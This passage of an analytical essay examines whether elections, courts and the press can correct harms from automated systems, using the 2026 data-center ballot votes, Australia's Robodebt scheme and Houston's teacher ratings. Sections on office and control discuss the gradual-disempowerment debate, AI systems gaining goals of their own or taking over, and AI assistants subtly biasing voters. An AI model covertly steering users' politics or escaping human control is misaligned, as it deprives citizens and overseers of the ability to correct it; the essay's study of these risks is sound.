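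## Elections

An election can remove a government without anyone refusing an order or withholding a payment. Nobody relies on pensioners for labor, yet they have one vote each, the same as workers. Automation therefore looks less likely to weaken the power of voters than that of strikers or taxpayers.

In the invented school district, parents who dislike the test ranking can vote out the school board, but several things have to happen before their children learn more. The parents have to notice the harm, which is hard while scores keep rising. They have to blame the right office, because replacing the board achieves nothing if the state requires the ranking. A candidate has to run on a promise to drop the ranking. After that candidate wins, principals and teachers still have to stop drilling.

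Voters are bad at punishing harm that arrives late. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. If an AI system optimizes a flawed proxy and the damage builds up slowly, the proxy could survive many elections. Voters may also feel a harm but care more about something else. The Dutch government resigned over a benefits scandal in January 2021, and the same parties returned to office after the election.

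### Who gets the blame when an algorithm decides

Politicians would have less to fear from voters who blamed AI systems for failures. After England's exam grading failed in 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The head of Ofqual resigned and the top civil servant at the Department for Education lost his job, but the education secretary stayed in his post for another year.

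Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people can avoid blame by relying on machines. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran a laboratory experiment in which people could delegate a task to a machine or to another person. When their choice led to harm, those who had used the machine escaped punishment more easily. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a judge who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice, and found no general drop in blame either way. Participants blamed the judge more if they thought the judge had agreed with the algorithm to avoid responsibility.

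*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) looks at how people divide blame among an AI system, its designers and its users. The more harmful or unfair people thought a decision was, the more they blamed the designers and users, while their view of the machine hardly changed. Some people blamed both the system and its developers, so blaming a machine does not necessarily mean excusing the people involved.

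In another experiment, described in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), people read about decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an algorithm alone, or by politicians acting on an algorithm's suggestions. They considered politicians acting alone the most democratic. They rated the quality of the process and its results about as highly when politicians used an algorithm as when they didn't, and they tended to see the algorithm alone as illegitimate. A government that automates a service might therefore lose little public support as long as a minister still signs the decisions.

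None of these experiments measured how people vote. They suggest that using an algorithm does not reliably protect a politician from blame. But voters can only dismiss politicians, so any anger they direct at the software company or the agency's managers does not count in the election.

### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress and many state governors. Voters in 10 states also decided local ballot measures about data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems and other online services. Local officials had often welcomed these projects for the jobs, investment and tax revenue they promised. Residents worried about the projects' effects on electricity bills, water, noise and land, which those economic figures don't measure.

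News reports disagree on the number of data center ballot measures. The best-supported total is 41, of which 40 went against the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes that total from CNBC, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* attributes it to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia as well. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), officials have counted the votes on all 41, although Ohio's election boards have until November 24 to certify their results.

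Other totals differ because they follow different rules about what to include. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, based on a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes zoning votes on data center sites, agreements with developers and purely advisory questions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year of at least 50 measures, with 47 decided and 46 of those in favor of limits.

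The data center measures differed a great deal. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists many of them. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (The New Republic, 2026) describes one in Kansas, and *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes one in Maine.

| Place | What voters decided |
|---|---|
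| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | A complete ban |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | A ban on data centers using more than 25 megawatts |
| A community in Kansas | A 10-year ban on those using over 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse |
| A community in Wisconsin | Voters must approve any development costing more than $450 million |
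| A community in Maine | A 180-day pause |
| A community in New Jersey | Rejection of an advisory question in favor of data centers |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejection of extra review for large industrial projects, the industry's only win |

No state voted on a statewide data center ban. Campaigners in Ohio wanted to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. They needed 413,488 valid signatures by July 1, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2026). The proposal did not qualify for the ballot, though it may return in a later year.

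The margins were large. In Urbana, 76 percent voted for a ban, and in Hubbard 77 percent did. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that 77 percent of 265,967 votes favored restrictions. That averages fewer than 7,000 votes per measure, so most of these places were small. People there were probably already angry, since citizens had started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

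These votes came closer to a complete correction than most elections do. Each question concerned one harm and named the remedy, so voters did not have to find a sympathetic candidate or guess which office to blame. The Kansas measure also addresses the commitment problem, because the local government cannot quietly drop the ban after the campaign.

It is less clear what the votes will stop. Many measures apply only above a certain size or for a limited time, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centers to gain, since they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal thought developers might move projects to other states. A town that blocks a data center has no vote on whether a hospital or bank uses one built elsewhere to make its decisions.

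### How much AI mattered to the midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

Exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted, show that many voters cared about data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report NBC News figures showing that 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. When asked about a new data center in their own community, 76 percent opposed it.

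Voters who call an issue "major" may say the same of a dozen others. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1 percent of respondents named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a recent Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject 10th out of 11. Cato has an interest in playing the issue down, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that it was not the most important one.

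Voters had many reasons other than AI to vote against the Republicans. In its national exit poll, CBS News (2026) interviewed thousands of voters and found that most called inflation a hardship. Most also thought that President Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration efforts had gone too far and that military action against Iran had been a mistake. These findings suggest that the elections were more a referendum on Trump than on AI, although an investment analyst told Reuters that they looked more like a referendum on AI.

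Opposition to data centers was associated with voting Democratic in an August survey of 1,000 adults reported in Talking Points Memo. Among those who opposed a local data center, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Some association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. But a single survey cannot show whether people chose Democrats because of data centers or turned against data centers because Democrats were attacking them. Most Republicans also opposed a new data center nearby, but they still mostly voted Republican.

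Ohio's Senate race shows how much data centers would have to sway voters to decide an election. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", won by 50 percent to 45.1, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). For the issue to have decided the race, about one voter in 40 would have had to switch from Husted to Brown because of it, or about one in 20 would have had to turn out for Brown only for that reason. That is possible, but in Cato's figures 55 percent of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, almost exactly the national share, even though Brown had built much of his campaign on the subject. CBS News (2026) found in its Ohio exit poll that Brown also led heavily among independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad.

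Slade and colleagues, who write for an advocacy outlet, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a federal pause on data centers, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. They do not compare these candidates with Democrats who had not backed a pause, many of whom also won. Because voters were turning against the party in power that year, that comparison would be more informative than a list of winners.

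An election forces a correction only when enough people would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 76 of every 100 voters oppose data centers, but only four would desert a candidate who supports them. If those four switch to the opponent, the candidate's margin falls by eight points. A politician who expects to win by 20 points can ignore that loss, but one who expects to win by five cannot. In a ballot measure on data centers, all 76 could vote against them directly, whichever candidate they support.

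The threat of losing office was enough to change some politicians' positions. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and beat him. Voters had reason to doubt a promise that Abbott made only when his job was at risk.

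Hinojosa has promised a moratorium, but she and the other new governors and members of Congress do not take office until January 2027. Federal law will be hard to change, because Trump favors light regulation and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Cato Institute expects more action in the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. Votes on data centers are also scheduled for December in Arkansas and North Dakota.

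### Money and persuasion

AI companies and investors tried to influence these elections. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported early in the year that the industry had contributed about $150 million. Leading the Future, a fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $125 million to oppose candidates of either party who favored regulation. Anthropic said in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

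The industry's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. By early 2026 he had faced over $1 million in negative advertising. An analyst told GZERO Media that the attacks might backfire by letting him run against "AI oligarchs", but Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. His loss in one crowded primary does not prove that the advertising beat him, and New York kept his law. Even so, other legislators now know that they might face similar attacks if they write such a bill.

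Spending was much less effective in November. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centers by about 100 to 1, and the companies lost almost everywhere. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, including $224 million in Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost. He was backing Republicans in general, so this spending was only partly in support of AI. Spending may matter more in a primary, where few people know the candidates, than in a vote on a nearby data center.

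AI could also persuade voters. A 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than changed answers on a questionnaire because donors have to give up money, but donating to a cause is not the same as changing one's vote.

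In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI models could change voters' candidate preferences. Before the 2024 election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the previously measured effect of political advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

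People in these experiments had agreed to take part, but a campaign's main difficulty is getting voters to listen at all. Suppose a campaign persuades a tenth of the electorate to talk with an AI system, and one in 25 of them switches to its candidate. The campaign gains 0.4 percent of the electorate, which moves the margin by 0.8 points. That would decide only very close races, and the other side can use the same tools. The danger is greater if half of all voters already ask an AI assistant about politics and the assistant leans one way. At the same rate, the margin would move by four points, and the losing side would have no comparable way to reply.

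The Cato Institute concludes that AI disinformation was not a serious problem in 2026, as in 2024, because most people are discerning and false content reaches mainly those who already believe it. Nobody reported a major disruption, which supports this conclusion. But fake videos circulate in public, where reporters can find them. A slight bias in AI systems' answers across millions of private conversations would be much harder to spot. It could also do more to hinder correction, because it could change what voters blame for their problems before any candidate offered a remedy.

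### Whether office would still mean control

A government elected on a promise to rein in AI can keep that promise only if holding office still gives its members power over the systems that do the work. Davidson finds it hard to see how heads of state and company bosses could lose that power unless the AI systems had goals of their own. He argues that leaders want to stay in control, would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and could watch the change happening and respond.

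Kulveit doubts that people with formal power would keep real power. The British state does much of its work in the name of the King, who decides almost none of it. Kulveit thinks the person at the top of a state or a large company is often closer to its servant than its master. If the US government's AI systems served the government as an institution, elected leaders would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens would resist that.

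Davidson asked why leaders would not notice this and adjust the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state would not pursue its official aims, such as protecting its people. Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author answered that leaders might see the problem and accept it. A ruler could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards, and every ruler who did so would put pressure on rivals to do the same. A defender of the argument added that leaders today often choose bad advisers, so having good ones available may not be enough.

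One commenter rejected the comparison with kings. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by surrender in the rest, which is a different danger from the slow one Kulveit describes.

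British history supports the commenter on the seventeenth century and Kulveit on the period after it. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a law, in 1708, and no army stopped her successors from doing it again. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government he disliked, but its replacement could not control the House of Commons, and within months he had to take the old ministers back. He still had the formal power to choose a government, but no government could last without the Commons' support.

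An elected government that could not run its tax office, hospitals or police without AI systems would depend on them much as William depended on the Commons. The comparison fails if the systems do what they are told. Members of the Commons defied William because they had their own voters and aims. Well-aligned AI systems would have no such reason to defy a minister, and Davidson's case rests largely on that. That case is weaker where a government cannot check whether a system is following its orders or has nothing to replace it with.

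Something like this happened in Texas on a small scale. After Governor Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some of them. The state then shut down its automatic permit system, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. The system had not been following the governor's order, and it took outsiders reading the records to discover this, but officials could still switch it off easily.

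Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further than Kulveit. He argues that autonomous AI is starting to escape law altogether, in democracies and dictatorships alike, because an AI system is not a legal person and threats of punishment have no effect on it. But governments have long regulated things they cannot punish, such as dangerous dogs and unsafe factories, by holding their owners responsible. Ohio's voters did not need to decide an AI model's legal category before banning the building that houses it. Veitch is more convincing about states that come to rely on AI for their own basic functions, because regulators would then be restricting something their own government needed.

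A critic of the disempowerment argument argued that majorities are already weaker than people assume. If most citizens wanted a particular company to switch off a data center, they could not reliably force it to, because the law protects the company. Someone replied that a large majority in Congress, backed by a large majority of voters, could pass a law to do it. The critic answered that majorities in Congress and among voters often want different things, partly because power is unevenly shared. The midterms fit both views, since 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, but approved projects will often go ahead until legislators change the law.

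Even if Davidson is right, his argument mainly reassures people who hold office. A president with dependable AI systems in the police, the tax office and the ministries could carry out a new policy quickly after an election, but could also refuse to leave after losing one. In January 2021, after losing the presidential election, Trump pressed Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, to "find" 11,780 votes, and he refused. If software counted the votes and ran the offices, fewer people would be in a position to refuse, and voters would need some other way to make the loser leave.

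## Courts

Courts can make an incumbent who loses an election leave office because judges decide disputes without counting how many people are on each side. After the 2020 election, Trump and his allies filed about 60 lawsuits challenging the results. Judges, including some Trump had appointed, rejected nearly all of them.

People who hold no public office and have no work to withhold can still use the courts to press for correction. One person can sue the government without persuading a majority. The government then has to respond, usually by giving its reasons and handing over documents. A ruling against the government binds it even when most voters like the policy.

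A lawsuit can fail at several points, though:

- The person suing needs standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Courts usually grant it only to people whom the decision has harmed.
- That person needs evidence, and the government often holds most of it.
- Lawyers cost money, and in many countries the losing side must also pay the winner's costs.
- The judge has to be independent, so that ministers cannot remove someone who rules against them.
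- Officials have to obey the ruling, because judges have no police of their own.

All of these mattered in the fight over Robodebt, an automated system the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to demand money from people who had received social security.

### How Robodebt worked

Centrelink, Australia's social security agency, bases a person's payment for each fortnight (two weeks) on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show only what each employer paid over a longer period, usually a year. When the records seemed to conflict and the person could not explain why, Centrelink used to get the fortnightly figures from the employer or the bank, according to *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020).

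Robodebt skipped that step. It divided the total pay evenly among the fortnights between the job's recorded start and end, and used the average as a proxy for actual earnings. Anyone who disagreed had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, then has no work and draws benefits from January to June. She stays on her employer's books, so the tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$10, so the system infers that Centrelink overpaid her by A$540 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. It demands A$7,020 that she does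 not owe.

If her employer had recorded that the job ended in December, the system would have divided her pay by 13 and found no debt. The errors therefore fell mainly on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits.

Robodebt allowed Centrelink to raise about 20,000 potential debts a week, as many as it had previously raised in a year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money that she said he did not owe.

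### The rulings that officials ignored

People who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. According to Shorten's *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, first ruled against the scheme on March 8, 2017. He found that averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. By the end of May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases.

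The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, found 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts calculated by averaging. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, another 114 rulings accepted the method, but the inquiry found that they had not considered the law that might make it unlawful.

The government could lose hundreds of cases and carry on because each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal heard these first appeals in private and did not publish its decisions. If the government had appealed, the cases would have moved to a level where rulings were public, so not appealing kept them out of sight. Losing also cost the government little, because the average claim was about A$4,100. If the 431 debts were of ordinary size, they came to less than A$2 million, or about a tenth of 1 percent of what the government was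 claiming.

Centrelink gave only 1.1 percent of robodebts a formal internal review, and some reviewers used income averaging again. The official who ran those reviews admitted at the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

Carney lost his position in September 2017, when the government did not renew his term. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. But tribunal members served for fixed terms, so a government that disliked their rulings could wait for those terms to expire. Australia's federal judges, by contrast, keep their posts until they are 70.

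In July 2017 a manager at the tax office also asked the department to stop using the office's data until it could explain how it was using them, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In August 2018 a law firm advising the Department of Social Services said in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked the firm to finish the advice, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

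### The case that ended the scheme

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service where Browne and Brumby-Rendell worked, took the question to the Federal Court in February 2019. Its client, Madeleine Masterton, had received a demand for A$3,725.04. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to A$602.87, and a second recalculation reduced it to zero. The government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

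This tactic could have protected the scheme for a long time. By cancelling one debt of a few thousand dollars, the government might avoid a ruling that threatened A$1.763 billion. Each new claimant would have faced the same response, and only someone willing to continue the case after getting their own money back could have helped the others.

The lawyers filed a second case in June 2019 for Deanna Amato, who had discovered her debt of A$3,215.38 when the government took her tax refund. Centrelink then obtained her payslips and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Centrelink's own figures, which she later got through a freedom-of-information request, showed that it had underpaid her by just over A$480. This time the court set a final hearing for December.

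Two weeks before the hearing, Centrelink told its staff to stop raising debts from income averaging alone. The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the government then wrote to the court conceding parts of the case. On November 27, 2019, the government agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid. Officials had no evidence that she earned the same amount every fortnight, and her own reports showed that she had not.

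The Amato case therefore ended the practice before a judge had heard the arguments. That was five months after Amato sued, nine months after Masterton sued and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. By then the scheme had run for more than four years.

Browne and Brumby-Rendell have an interest in crediting their own case, but the timing supports them. Reporters, campaigners and two parliamentary inquiries had criticized Robodebt since 2017, but the government had made only small changes. These critics probably helped by finding claimants and making the scheme embarrassing to defend. Gordon Legal, a private law firm, also announced in September 2019 that it was preparing a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

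Most of the people harmed were unemployed or studying, so the government did not need their work, and no general election was due until 2022. They won because the Social Security Act required a fortnightly calculation and a court could enforce that requirement. This is good evidence that law can protect people without economic leverage. But their lawyers depended on public money, which a government can cut.

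### What compensation required

Ending the scheme did not return the money it had collected. The class action began on November 19, 2019, and the government at first argued that it could keep some of the money because some people might in fact have been overpaid. In May 2020 it promised refunds. The rest of the claim, largely for interest, settled in November 2020, on the first day of the trial.

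| Approved or announced | What the government agreed to | People |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2020 | Cancel A$1.763 billion of debts and refund the A$751 million it had collected | 433,000 with debts, 381,000 of whom had paid |
| June 2021 | Pay A$112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 |
| June 2026 | Pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs | About 125,000 who registered |

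The 2021 settlement came to about A$260 per person after A$8.4 million in legal costs. Gordon Legal had agreed to charge nothing if it lost and to pay any costs the court awarded against its clients, and Justice Bernard Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the case without that agreement.

Murphy also thought the evidence did not show that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. More evidence emerged after Labor won the May 2022 election and set up the Royal Commission that August. The government had to produce more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's preface, and 115 witnesses gave evidence. The inquiry reported in July 2023 that some officials had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

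In September 2024, Gordon Legal used the new evidence to reopen the 2021 settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the new agreement at A$548.5 million in total, and the court approved it on June 23, 2026. Compensation averages A$3,800 per person, more than 14 times the earlier figure. Some payments will not begin until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

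Individuals had much less success getting documents. In 2017, Justin Warren, a technology expert, asked for papers on the scheme's origins. After a long dispute, the tribunal released one of the 12 papers he was still seeking, according to the Grata Fund, which supports public-interest lawsuits.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so outside experts could check them, and that the tribunal's successor publish important social security rulings. The Australian Government accepted the commission's 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but did not adopt its closing proposal to repeal the rule that lets ministers withhold Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. In March 2026, Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, was still asking for a law to govern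 automated decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

### The Houston teachers

In 2011 the school district in Houston, Texas, began rating teachers with a formula owned by SAS, a software company. The formula compared the growth in the test scores of each teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of error. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest rating. The district aimed to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, though it removed 20 to 25 percent a year.

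Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014. Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that teachers had no way to check their scores. SAS would not show the formula even to the district, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access than any teacher. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly, because changing one score meant rerunning the whole analysis and might change everyone else's.

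Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples. An appeals court had ruled that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger claim, and he let it go to trial. He said SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on scores they could not independently test and to pay US$237,000 in legal costs, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from AFT, the national teachers' union.

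The teachers also argued that the formula was a bad measure of good teaching, the claim most relevant to proxy drift. Smith dismissed it without deciding whether it was true. Under the Constitution, a policy like this needs only some rational connection to its goal, so governments may use what he called "blunt tools". Parents who asked an American court to strike down the test ranking in the invented school district would probably lose for the same reason.

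The teachers could sue because their contracts gave them a legal right to their jobs. If the district had replaced them with AI tutors chosen by the same formula, nobody would have lost a job over a wrong score, and the pupils would have had no such contract. Automation can therefore weaken a legal challenge by removing the people with standing to bring it, even if the laws and judges stay the same.

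### Decisions that no official can explain

Robodebt's mistake was easy to explain to a judge, because anyone can see that a yearly average does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. A modern AI model may reach a decision through billions of numerical settings that even its developers cannot translate into reasons. Publishing the algorithm, as the Royal Commission recommended, would help much less with such a model.

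The Houston ruling might not help much either. Smith treated a score as accurate if the company had calculated it correctly with its own method and the right data. A company could meet that standard by letting teachers run its AI model and reproduce their scores, even if the model measured the wrong thing.

However, a lack of reasons can also hurt the government. Amato did not have to explain how Robodebt worked or prove what officials had been thinking. The officials needed evidence that she owed the money, and they had none. A government that cancelled someone's benefits with no evidence except an AI system's output would be in a similar position. The rules on who has to prove what are therefore crucial. Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption helped prosecutors convict hundreds of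 people who ran post offices, using evidence from faulty accounting software.

Judges have some ways around trade secrecy. In February 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that customers are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

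Wisconsin's supreme court was more accepting in 2016, when it let judges consider a secret score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided the score did not decide the sentence. Houston's school district similarly argued that the officers who heard dismissal cases could give teachers' scores as much or as little weight as they liked. Smith did not believe this, because the district had set targets for removing teachers with low scores. Requiring a person to approve a decision is a weak safeguard if that person is not really free to disagree.

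### More lawsuits and the same number of judges

AI also makes it cheaper to sue. Lynn White, a tenant in California, overturned an eviction after using chatbots to look for errors in the earlier decisions and draft her court papers. Most people with a claim like hers cannot afford a lawyer, and many give up.

Claims are rising in some places. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, received about 31,500 applications in the year to June 2023 and about 44,000 in the year to June 2025. Its president, Adam Hatcher, attributed much of the growth to AI tools and expected more than 50,000 applications in the following year. New employment laws also gave workers more reasons to apply during this period, so AI probably explains only part of the rise.

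Robodebt might have been harder to sustain if appeals had been easier. When Centrelink was raising 20,000 potential debts a week, a review rate of 1.1 percent meant about 220 reviews a week. If AI had helped a tenth of the people affected to challenge their debts, Centrelink would have faced 2,000 reviews a week and would have needed staff to find the payslips it had tried to do without. People could put pressure on the government this way without withholding any work, though the pressure would weaken if the agency used AI to answer the appeals.

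Many AI-written claims are also bad. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of cases in which courts found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, such as rulings that do not exist. The list had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025, and many of them involved people without lawyers. Judges and opponents have to check these filings, which leaves them less time for sound claims.

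Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 1,000. If filings rise to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a year, and after four years a new case waits two years for a decision. If the government has already taken someone's money, it can wait longer than that person can. Courts could hire more judges or filter out weak claims by machine, but a careless filter might reject the first claim about a new kind of harm.

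### AI as a judge

Overworked judges have reasons to use AI themselves. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that members of their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained serious errors. Both had withdrawn the orders after lawyers noticed the mistakes. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, went further the next month by introducing an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. A person reviews each decision.

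Faster and cheaper rulings could help people like the victims of Robodebt, most of whom never got a hearing. But an AI judge's independence would depend on who chose and updated it. An Australian government that wanted to get rid of a tribunal member had to wait for his term to end, and he was then free to criticize it in public. A government that ran the court's AI system could change how it ruled with an update that nobody outside noticed. If the agency and the court both used the same company's model, the court might also repeat the agency's mistake.

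Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave law out of their analysis but suggest that similar arguments apply to it. Robodebt and Houston support only part of this view. In both cases the people who sued won without striking or threatening revolt, and officials obeyed. Obeying may have been easy because the officials had little to lose by stopping the programs. It would be harder if a government could not run its services without the system a judge had ordered it to switch off.

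A government can also change the law that a claim depends on. In 2016 Australia's Parliament removed a six-year limit on collecting old social security debts, which exposed more people to Robodebt's demands. In 2025 it retrospectively approved income apportionment, a different method of spreading people's pay across fortnights, which Centrelink had used until 2020 and lawyers had challenged. The Houston teachers had stronger protection because their claim rested on the US Constitution, which no school board or ordinary majority in Congress can amend.

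## The press

Most people wronged by a government agency do not know how many others it has wronged in the same way. A parent who receives a letter unfairly demanding money may assume that she filled in a form badly. A reporter who collects fifty such letters can show the public that the agency keeps making the same mistake, and can find out and report who chose the method. Robodebt survived hundreds of tribunal defeats partly because few people outside the government could collect the cases and show the pattern.

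Reporters can help people notice a harm and trace its cause, but they cannot order an agency to correct it. An agency faces consequences for refusing only if voters, members of parliament, judges or lenders act on what they read.

### Relief in India and borrowing in the United States

Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, studied India's 16 main states from 1958 to 1992. State governments distribute food and pay for relief after floods and other disasters. In the paper's model, some politicians always help, some never do, and the rest help if it wins them votes. Flood victims can see for themselves whether help came, but other poor people, who might need help next time, learn about it mostly from the news.

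Suppose 30 of every 100 voters are poor farmers, and a flood ruins ten of them. A minister who sends help wins the votes of those ten. If five of the other 20 read about it in newspapers, he wins 15 votes in all, and if 15 do, he wins 25. The relief costs the same either way, so he has more reason to send it where more people read newspapers.

The Indian data fit this account. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with typical newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more food, while a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the sample distributed 2.28 percent more. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the result, and those in Hindi and English made no clear difference. Regional papers are more likely to cover a local flood, and its victims are more likely to be able to read them. The difference between languages also makes general prosperity or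 better schooling a less likely explanation, since either would probably have raised the circulation of all newspapers.

The size of the effect is less certain. Besley and Burgess report that 1 percent more circulation went with 5.5 percent more spending on disaster relief. At that rate, 10 percent more circulation would go with more than 50 percent more spending, which seems too much for newspapers alone to explain. States also responded more strongly where turnout was higher and the parties were closely matched, so newspapers probably worked by making politicians worry about the next election.

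American newspapers seem to affect what local governments pay to borrow. Towns and counties borrow by selling bonds, and lenders charge more when they expect officials to waste money. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, studied 204 newspaper closures between 1996 and 2015, including daily papers that cut back to fewer than four days a week. From three years after a closure, the interest rate on new bonds was 0.055 percentage points higher. It was 0.106 points higher on bonds repaid from the earnings of a single project, such as a toll road.

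Gao and colleagues put the cost at about $650,000 for an average bond issue of $65 million. That figure assumes a rise of 0.1 percentage points lasting ten years, so their main estimate of 0.055 points implies about $360,000.

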